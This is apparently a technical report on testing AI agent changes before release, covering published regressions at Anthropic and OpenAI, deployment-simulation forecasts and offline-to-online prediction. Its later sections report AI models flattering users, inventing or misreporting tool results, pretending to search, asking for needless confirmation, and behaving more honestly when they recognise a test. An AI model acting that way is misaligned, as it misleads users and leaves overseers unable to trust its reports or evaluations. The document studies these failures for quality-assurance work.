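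An idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the software repeats a request, offers better protection. It lets the service recognise the repeat and return the first result instead of acting again. In another trial in the same experiments, Opus 5.5 included such a key, and its retry caused no duplicate. The shop's code should create the key, so that safety doesn't depend on the model including one. Separate tests should check that the code doesn't create a new key for each attempt, which would give no protection, or base the key only on the order number, which would block a legitimate second refund for another item in the same order.

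### One agent or several

Splitting work among several agents is a larger change, and its effect depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations. They kept the tools, prompts and total number of iterations the same. In one design the agents worked independently, in another a central agent directed them, in a third they debated as equals, and in the fourth a central agent directed them but they also communicated directly with each other.

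| Type of task | Single agent's success | Relative change with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can research at the same time. In the crafting game, each step depends on the last, and the agents used their budget on messages about work that one agent could do directly. Overall, the multi-agent designs averaged 0.3% below the single agent's score and used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens.

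Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The shop's agent succeeds about 90% of the time, and a refund is a sequence of dependent steps, so the shop has little reason to expect a gain. The threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains less than 40% of the variation in held-out results. Two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, and the AI models tested date from 2025.

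From an analysis of tokens in the trajectories, Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central agent. These figures are easy to misread as increases in task failures. The multi-agent designs had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's failure rate.

Adding a second agent as a checker can also help less than expected. If the first agent makes a serious error in 10% of cases and the checker misses 10% of errors, independent failures would let a serious error through in 1% of cases. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying the two rates isn't valid. The team should run both agents together and count the errors that remain.

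The shop should also compare cost per completed task rather than per agent, because it pays for the total. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as the number of agents grew.

### When changes interact

Changes to different parts of an agent can be harmless separately but harmful together, just as two lines of a prompt can. Suppose a new prompt tells the agent never to ask customers for something they have already provided, and a new memory policy writes shorter summaries, which keep Dana's postcode but leave out whether she passed the identity check. If only the summaries changed, the agent would ask again and repeat the check, and if only the prompt changed, it would still know the result. With both changes, it may see the postcode, assume that the check succeeded and pay.

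If the success rates are 90% with neither change, 90% with the new prompt, 89% with the new memory policy and 80% with both, the interaction is

$$(80-89)-(90-90) = -9 \text{ points}.$$

Testing each change separately would suggest a loss of only 1 point. Measuring an interaction to the same precision as a comparison of two versions takes about four times as many trials in total, because it combines four noisy rates instead of two.

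Salle and colleagues found that when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced papers about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. A team that tested the cheaper summaries only with Opus would have missed this drop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the result of removing a component holds only for the configuration tested.

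An old and a new version of each of the five parts make $2^5 = 32$ combinations. Testing all of them is possible but may not give a clear answer. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on 100 questions with a small model. Tools alone scored 0.284, and all five components together scored 0.210. The paper's statistical model with interactions between pairs of components fitted the data too closely to be reliable, and a simpler model without interactions did better on standard criteria. The highest of 32 scores is also probably due in part to luck.

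A cheaper approach is pairwise testing, which covers every pair of settings at least once. It relies on the observation, which *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) repeats for software in general, that most faults involve only a few components. Six runs are enough for five parts:

| Run | Prompt | Tools | Model | Memory policy | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Old | Old | Old |
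| 2 | New | New | New | New | New |
| 3 | New | New | New | Old | Old |
| 4 | New | Old | Old | New | New |
| 5 | Old | New | Old | New | Old |
| 6 | Old | Old | New | Old | New |

For any two columns, the table contains all four combinations of old and new. It also includes the current configuration and the full release candidate. If some combinations can't work, such as when the new prompt refers to a tool that only the new set has, the team needs a different table.

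Pairwise coverage can miss faults that occur only when three particular settings are combined. There are 80 ways to set three of the five parts, and these six runs include only 56. None combines the new prompt and the new model with the old tools. The shop would create that combination if it released everything and then withdrew the new tools after a complaint. It should test any configuration it might roll back to.

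The six runs may miss a fault even when the table includes the pair that causes it. The method works best for faults that appear every time, such as a crash, but an agent's fault may lower the success rate by 3 points in a single run. A failure in run 4 could also come from the prompt, the memory policy, the orchestration or any combination of them. And if every task starts with an empty memory, all six runs will miss a fault that appears only after 50 sessions. The shop should therefore include some of the multi-session sequences in each run, and put the exact release candidate through the full gate.

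## Regressions that passed the tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of regressions that passed their tests and reached customers. The accounts cover how particular faults got through but not how many regressions the suites caught, because companies rarely publicise faults they stop before release. A company with three regressions to report might have a suite that caught 97 out of 100 or one that caught none out of three.

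Outsiders also can't check the companies' accounts of these regressions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

### Claude Code: the default effort setting

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

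| Change | In effect | Sessions affected | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Those on the default setting | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Those left idle for over an hour | Found no fault |
| Word limits in the prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Any, including those on the new Opus 4.7 | Found no drop |

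The first change made medium effort the default, a trade-off that Anthropic misjudged. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and the extra tokens counted towards users' limits. Anthropic's tests showed a small loss of quality at medium effort, which it accepted in return for shorter waits. In a Hacker News thread in early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team still called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users. Another commenter hadn't noticed the new default until the output "nosedived", and lost about a day repairing the work.

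Anthropic's evaluations did detect this loss, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) counts it among three problems they failed to catch. The evaluations couldn't show how much users would mind the loss, and adding more tasks would only have measured it more precisely.

Testing the medium default on a small, random share of users first could have helped, though it would have delayed the change by a few weeks. The team would have needed to compare complaints and abandoned work between users with and without the new default. Counting how many people switched back to high effort would have misled the team, because most users kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. The trial was an obvious idea, since Anthropic already knew it was trading quality for speed.

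### Claude Code: reasoning lost after an idle hour

The second change put the agent into a state that no test had reached. Claude Code sends the whole conversation with every request, and Anthropic's servers cache the earlier part so they don't have to process it again. The cache expires after an idle hour. Cherny explained in a Hacker News thread started by 6keZbCECT2uB that resuming a 900,000-token session could then use up a significant share of a customer's allowance. The team tried several remedies, including removing parts of the conversation, and found that old reasoning was the best part to remove.

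The first request after the pause was supposed to tell the server to keep only the latest block of reasoning, and later requests were supposed to send the full reasoning history again. Because of a bug, every later request repeated the instruction to discard older reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning that had led to its approach. Discarding the reasoning also caused more cache misses, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits sooner than expected.

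The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, were routine for some customers. The software developer Willison (2026) had 11 open and estimated spending more time in them than in new sessions. Shorter pauses are common too. SyFI TraceLab estimates from traces of real Claude and Codex sessions that up to 54% of the newly processed input in steps started by a user was input whose cache had expired while the person was away.

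A short test could have caught the bug:

1. Script the model's replies and build up a session with several blocks of reasoning.
2. Move the clock forward by 61 minutes.
3. Send three more messages and record what the program sends to the server.
4. Check that the instruction to discard reasoning appears in the first request and in neither of the others.

Sending only one message after the pause would have missed the fault, because the first request was correct. The test needs no calls to a real model, so it would take an engineer perhaps a few hours. The engineer who made the change could have known to write it, because the clearing was already designed to happen once.

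The test would also have had to use the same settings as customers. An experiment that ran only inside Anthropic made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public build.

Monitoring might also have pointed to the bug. In February, Willison (2026) had quoted a Claude Code engineer as saying that the team runs alerts on the cache's hit rate and treats a low rate as an incident. Anthropic doesn't say whether these alerts went off. The bug affected only some sessions, so the overall hit rate may have barely changed.

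Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but a trial on one known bug can't show how often the reviewer would flag sound changes.

### Claude Code: the word limits

In the third case, the suite was too narrow to catch the regression. Anthropic added the word limits to the prompt because Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor. Several weeks of testing on the evaluations Anthropic had chosen showed no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop.

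Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how noisy they were, so the 3% drop on one evaluation could be due to chance. But scores fell by that amount for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

A large company can afford to run enough trials to detect such a drop. If the 3% means 3 percentage points and the results vary as much as in the shop's paired comparison, it takes about 1,170 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports a mean cost of $0.73 per trial for a year-old release of Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. At that price, the comparison would cost about $1,700. This is only a rough guide, because that release didn't use extended reasoning by default. The study's 45 tasks would be too few to detect a 3-point drop, since the 95% interval for that release's pass rate ran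 from 61% to 86%.

If Anthropic had required every prompt change to go through the broad evaluations, it would have caught the harm from the word limits without having to predict how it would happen. This assumes those evaluations existed before the release, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

### Why the causes were hard to separate

Someone who complained about Claude Code on April 1 might have been affected by the lower effort, the lost reasoning or both. When Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, people who resumed idle sessions still had the bug. The company introduced the word limits six days after fixing that bug. Together, the changes looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

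Customers' own records gave useful evidence but could also mislead an auditor. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. A regression suite could track this shift by counting the files an agent reads before its first edit. However, Cherny pointed out that local transcripts lacked the model's reasoning because an earlier change had hidden it from the display, although the model was still reasoning.

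OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex in the autumn of 2025. To investigate complaints, it moved all its staff to the set-up that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and results declined when a session was summarised repeatedly. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a fault in how the software restricted the model's output made the model switch languages mid-answer.

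The investigation also missed a regression that had shipped on October 1. Fitch, the developer who reported it in January 2026, traced it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to code that altered the environment variables (settings that programs inherit from the system) of the commands Codex ran. This code ran only in release builds, so a test on a development build would have passed. According to Fitch, the regression affected only certain set-ups and produced no obvious error message.

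### GPT-4o: good scores and overruled doubts

OpenAI's best-known regression came from the model itself. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, changed the system prompt that night, and started to restore the previous version the next day.

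OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the update's sycophancy to a combination of changes to the use of memory, user feedback and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's responses, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

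The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did A/B tests with a small number of users. However, the A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the model had been trained to get. The tests could show that users liked the responses, but users can like a flattering answer that gives bad advice.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because results from users were positive, and later said this was the wrong call. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone called the update too sycophantic and that management approved it to prioritise engagement.

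No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers already had ways to do so. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes one such measure. It takes the questions that a model answers correctly without context, adds a history that favours a wrong answer, and calculates

$$\text{sycophancy} = \frac{\text{correct answers that switch to the favoured wrong answer}}{\text{answers that were correct without the history}} .$$

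The study supplies the history either as a chat or through one of three memory systems. The memory systems are relevant to GPT-4o because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Such tests can take little enough compute to repeat throughout training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at every released checkpoint of several small models, using one 24-gigabyte graphics card per job.

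Factual questions might not reveal that a model praises reckless plans, so the suite would also need conversations about personal decisions, sorted by topic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of personal-guidance conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. If an update doubled a 9% rate, about 175 conversations with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

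OpenAI could have known to test for sycophancy, because its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy." Even with such tests, management might have overruled a poor score, just as it overruled the testers. At the time, OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress and did not let them block a launch.

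### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

An agent can also get worse when neither its model nor its own software has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that ran Claude in August and September 2025.

The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5, and a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Some had many messages misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

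A fault this rare hardly changes an average score. Suppose an agent normally passes 90% of its tasks and the fault ruins 0.8% of trials. The pass rate falls by 0.7 points, and detecting that drop with 80% probability takes about 22,000 trials of each version. The actual effect on scores was probably smaller, since Anthropic says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Sending a few short requests and checking which servers answer them would take far less work. Engineers could have foreseen the need for this test once there were two groups of servers.

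The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies or caused obvious syntax errors in code. A script can count unexpected characters with little computation, and Anthropic has since added such tests to its release process. A general check for characters outside the user's language would have caught much of the problem, even though few people would have thought to look for Thai in particular before the incident.

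The third fault was the hardest to anticipate. The system chose each token using a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones for certain batch sizes. A December 2024 workaround for another problem hid this error until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the underlying cause. Comparing the fast method with an exact one would have exposed the error, and that needs only computing time. But a brief comparison could easily have passed, because the bug came and went depending on earlier operations and even on whether debugging tools were running.

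Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and couldn't easily connect users' complaints to particular changes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

### What the companies promised to change

| Incident | Main changes promised |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Sycophancy tests before release; power to block a launch over behaviour even when A/B results are good; an optional early-testing phase for users; more weight on expert testing; notice of subtle updates and their known limitations |
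| Claude infrastructure, August and September 2025 | Evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones; continuous evaluation on production systems; better tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | More staff on the exact public build; broad evaluations on each model for every prompt change; prompt lines for one model kept away from others; waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality; code review with access to more of the relevant code |

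Later evidence on these promises is limited. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, but the newer model still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn in the test conversations. The continuous evaluations Anthropic promised in 2025 didn't prevent the Claude Code regressions, which arose in the agent's own software. Anthropic doesn't say whether the evaluations covered that software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (October 2026) reported that Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code and that the team still lacked one of the controls it wanted for reviewing changes.

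Anthropic's 2026 promises best address the regression from the word limits, because they include a broad evaluation of every prompt change. They do less to address the idle-hour bug. Wider use of the public build might not have exposed that bug, since the display change suppressed it there too, and Anthropic's published list doesn't include a test that resumes an idle session and continues for several turns.

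## Whether offline results predict results in production

Suppose the shop's new agent version wrongly refuses a refund in 2% of offline tasks and scores 3 percentage points higher on the whole suite than the old version. The team may want to use these results to predict how often the agent will wrongly refuse real customers next month, and whether the new version will serve customers better than the old one. A suite can predict one of these well and the other poorly. Tasks built from past incidents can't show how often a failure will occur, but they may still rank the two versions correctly. Tasks sampled from real traffic might predict the rate of wrong refusals well but still be a poor guide to which version serves customers better, if the 3-point gain comes from tidier wording that customers don't care about.

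### Forecasting how often a failure will occur

OpenAI has tested a method for the first kind of forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
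2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and freeze it. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

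Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to invented tool results, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business customers, Codex, conversations with attachments and users who hadn't agreed to share their data, so the main results describe ordinary chat better than work by agents.

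The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common, and compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. The comparison covered nine kinds of misbehaviour over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the existing tests did so in seven (54%).

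The gap is less certain than the percentages suggest, because the two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases. The exact paired test needs at least six differing cases to reach significance. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where the existing tests had found no failures in any release and so couldn't predict a change.

A harder test is whether the simulation predicts better than simply assuming that each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. The table shows the rates for four of these kinds per 100,000 replies.

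| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A team can't know in advance which rates will change, but it would never get a warning by assuming that they stay the same. With the simulation, OpenAI would have had warning that the rate of false reports about tools was about to triple.

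The simulation's worst forecast is in the last row. It was 21 times too low and predicted a fall in a rate that tripled. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would still have discovered this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model with which it first appeared. The method can therefore reveal a problem but badly misjudge how often it occurs.

The researchers also revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release. They improved the simulation and updated the forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the production results.

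### Why tools make forecasting harder

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer the openings of its own real conversations. The model and conversations were the same as in production, so any difference had to come from the test conditions. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With perfect test conditions, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

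They suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software used in production. A more fundamental problem is that a tool's response depends on the state of the world when the agent calls it.

The shop would have this problem if it tested the new version on Dana's complaint from last month while `look_up_order` read today's database. The order would already show her refund, so a correct agent would fail, just as it does after an incomplete reset. The shop needs the database as it was when Dana wrote.

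A shop with regular backups could manage that. It is much harder for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls to files, servers and outside services. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would solve the problem of state, but the agent could then leak data or damage something during the test, which is the harm the forecast is meant to help prevent.

Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulator four aids:

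- The original trajectory, so that an identical call could get the identical result.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their results.
- Read-only access to network services.

A judge model then saw the real ending of a trajectory and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The simulator and the judge were both GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots.

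More direct evidence is that the same model misbehaved at similar rates in real and simulated trajectories. The paper also gives forecasts for staff use of GPT-5.5, but no production results to check them against.

A small company can use the same method for common failures. If it samples 2,000 replies and finds a wrong refusal in 2% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the rate per reply runs from about 1.4% to 2.6%. The rate per conversation is usually higher. If 0.5% of replies contain some fault and the faults are independent, about 3% of six-reply conversations will contain at least one.

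Offline tests can't reliably measure how often rare failures happen. A fault as common as the calculator trick would appear three or four times in 10,000 replies, too few to estimate its rate with any precision. Even OpenAI's sample has this limit. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

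### Whether a higher score means better service

Teams usually validate an offline test by comparing its scores with human labels on individual answers. Schultzberg argues that a release decision instead needs evidence on whether changes that raise the offline score also improve results for customers. Each past change provides one data point, which pairs its offline gain with the online gain measured in an A/B test, no matter how many answers were scored.

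The team needs a property that Schultzberg calls trial-level surrogacy. The term comes from medicine, where a blood marker may predict which patients survive, yet drugs that improve the marker may not help anyone live longer. The shop could see the same pattern. Customers who get a correct refund decision probably rate the agent higher than those who don't. But if a new version makes more correct decisions by asking three extra questions, it may annoy enough customers to lower the average rating.

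Noise makes the relationship between offline and online gains look weaker than it is. Schultzberg's example is a support agent with a log of 200 past changes. The true offline gains have a variance of 4, so a typical change moves the offline score by about 2 points. The true online gains, in the share of cases the agent resolves, have a variance of 0.09, so a typical change moves that share by about 0.3 points. These offline gains explain 60% of the variation in the online gains ($R^2 = 0.6$).

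The company never sees the true gains, only estimates with standard errors of 1 point offline and 0.3 points online. The $R^2$ that it observes is therefore

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \frac{4}{4+1^2} \times \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.3^2} \times 0.6 = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24 .$$

To correct for noise, a company can subtract the known noise from the observed variances before calculating $R^2$. Without this correction, a company that got 0.24 would conclude that its suite is nearly useless. In simulations with 200 changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and noise as large as the effects, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average and the corrected one too high by 0.03. A single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

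### How large an offline gain has to be

Even a true $R^2$ of 0.6 leaves a lot of doubt about any one change. In the same example, the average change gains 0.5 points offline and 0.05 points online. If gains follow a normal distribution, a new change with an observed offline gain of $x$ points has an expected online gain of

$$0.05 + 0.093\,(x-0.5),$$

and the true online gain varies around this with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. For the risk of shipping a useless or harmful change to be at most 5%, the expected gain must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or 0.356 points. Solving for $x$ gives an offline gain of about 3.8 points.

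Under Schultzberg's rule, a team ships changes above this threshold, discards those below a matching lower one, and A/B tests the rest. The table shows what happens at a 5% risk as the relationship gets stronger.

| True $R^2$ | Offline gain needed to ship | Shipped | Discarded | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.3 points | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 3.8 points | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
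| 0.9 | 2.4 points | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |

So even a suite that predicts online results very well would replace fewer than a third of the A/B tests, and a noisier suite would replace almost none. When the shop ran its 200 tasks once with each version, the standard error of the difference was 2.9 points instead of 1. With that much noise and an $R^2$ of 0.6, the threshold rises to about 11 points, but an agent that already passes 90% of its tasks can gain at most 10.

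The shop also has too little traffic to collect the log. Measuring a success rate near 90% to within a standard error of 0.3 points takes about 20,000 conversations with each version, or four months of the shop's traffic. At that pace, measuring 200 changes would take 67 years. A company with a hundred times the traffic could collect the same log in eight months.

A large log isn't enough if it mixes different kinds of change. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, offline gains predicted online gains well for one kind of change, such as prompt edits ($R^2$ of 0.72), but hardly at all for another, such as model swaps (0.02). Pooling the two gave an $R^2$ of 0.27. When the rule used the pooled data to decide on changes of the second kind, 10.6% of those it shipped were useless or harmful, twice the intended risk. Using only data on that kind, the rule would have sent every one of them to an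 A/B test.

### Evidence from headlines and a bank

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 real headline changes from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online result was the share of readers who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, yet the corrected $R^2$ was only 0.023. At a 10% risk, the rule required a gain of 134 points, which is more than the 100-point rating scale allows, so every change had to go to an A/B test.

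This is weak evidence against offline tests in general. A clear headline may satisfy the reader's curiosity without a click, so the rating and the outcome measured different things, as Schultzberg acknowledges. But the example shows that measuring more precisely can't fix a test that measures the wrong quality.

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, reports a much closer relationship. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support agents that the bank built by testing each version offline and then running an A/B test. They report that offline scores correlated strongly with online results for the agent that handles card deliveries. In the A/B test, the share of cases resolved without a person rose by 29 percentage points over earlier versions, and a satisfaction score based on willingness to recommend the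 bank rose by 37 points.

Gains that large are easier to predict than the fractions of a point in Schultzberg's example. Nubank also A/B tested only versions that held steady or improved offline, so its results can't show whether the rejected versions would have done badly. Some problems appeared only online. For example, the agent that explains products resolved slightly fewer cases than before because some requests to the language model failed temporarily.

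### Why some approved changes still need an A/B test

A company that ships changes on offline evidence alone, and runs A/B tests only when that evidence is inconclusive, stops learning whether the evidence is still reliable. If large offline gains no longer help customers, perhaps because developers have learned to optimize for the LLM judge's scores, the results of the remaining A/B tests may not change. Schultzberg proves that no analysis of those tests can detect the problem.

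A team can solve this by running A/B tests on a random sample of the approved changes. The sample has to be random because testing only the changes the team doubts will give an unrepresentative result.

A company may have to consider many changes before audits detect a problem. At a 10% risk, the shipped changes in Schultzberg's example gain 0.38 points online on average. If that average fell to zero, about seven audits would detect the drop 80% of the time. But a company following the rule ships only 14% of changes at that risk, so if it audits one in five of those, it has to consider about 250 changes to get seven audits.

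### When customers or data change

Anyone who forecasts from past conversations assumes that future ones will be similar. A difference between the two, called distribution shift, can change an agent's success rate even when the agent hasn't changed.

The simplest kind is a change in the mix of requests. Suppose the shop's agent succeeds in 94% of ordinary conversations and 74% of those about returns after the 30-day limit. If late returns make up 10% of conversations, the overall rate is

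$$0.9 \times 94\% + 0.1 \times 74\% = 92\%.$$

In January, people return presents bought in November, so the share of late returns rises to 30% and the overall pass rate falls to 88%. The shop can predict this drop by weighting each slice's pass rate by the slice's expected share of next month's traffic. Results can differ widely between slices in practice. In the tests Lu and colleagues built with companies, average scores ranged from 62 out of 100 for technology research to 30 for human resources.

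Reweighting doesn't help when a slice changes or a new kind of request appears. If the shop starts to sell furniture, customers will ask about collection from home, and no old conversation covers that. The agent can also change what people ask for. If a new version gives refunds more readily, more customers with weak claims may write in. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle*, LinkedIn engineers Ray, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning that the machine-learning models their agents build can behave differently once traffic, data and user feedback shift, even when offline results are equal or better.

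In OpenAI's data, the rate of most kinds of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between one release and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent traffic. They also repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a modest loss for conversations about two years out of date.

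### Models that recognise tests

An offline result can also mislead if the model notices the test and changes its behavior. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether trajectories came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the trajectories from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`. Simulated deployments, which start from real conversations, looked about as natural as production traffic.

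Newer models often consider whether a task is a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, in the institute's earlier tests, Claude Opus 4.6 could identify evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

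It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own safety audits and judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

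*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that suggests how this could distort a comparison of two models. Two Claude models received a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut, with and without a line that described the task as part of a benchmark.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no mention of a test | Took the shortcut, told of a test |
|---|---|---|
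| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model looks 46 points better when both models can identify the test, but only 23 points better otherwise. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. Signs of a test are less likely to change a model's behavior on a refund task than on a test of honesty. Still, a team that swaps models could run some tasks twice, once in realistic form and once with an obvious sign of a test, and distrust the results if the gap between the two versions differs between models.

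### Shadow runs, gradual rollout and A/B tests

Some questions can be answered only with live traffic. Three common methods provide it, with different risks for customers.

| Method | What it adds to offline tests | What it exposes users to |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run: the new version receives copies of live requests, and customers see only the old version's replies | Today's requests, real load and real response times | A second system handles their data, and may repeat an action if it can write to live systems |
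| Gradual rollout: the new version serves a small share of customers, then more | Whole conversations, real payments and faults that nobody foresaw | Any fault in the new version, for a limited number of people |
| A/B test: the system assigns customers to the old or new version at random | A fair measurement of the difference between versions | A possibly worse version, for as long as the test lasts |

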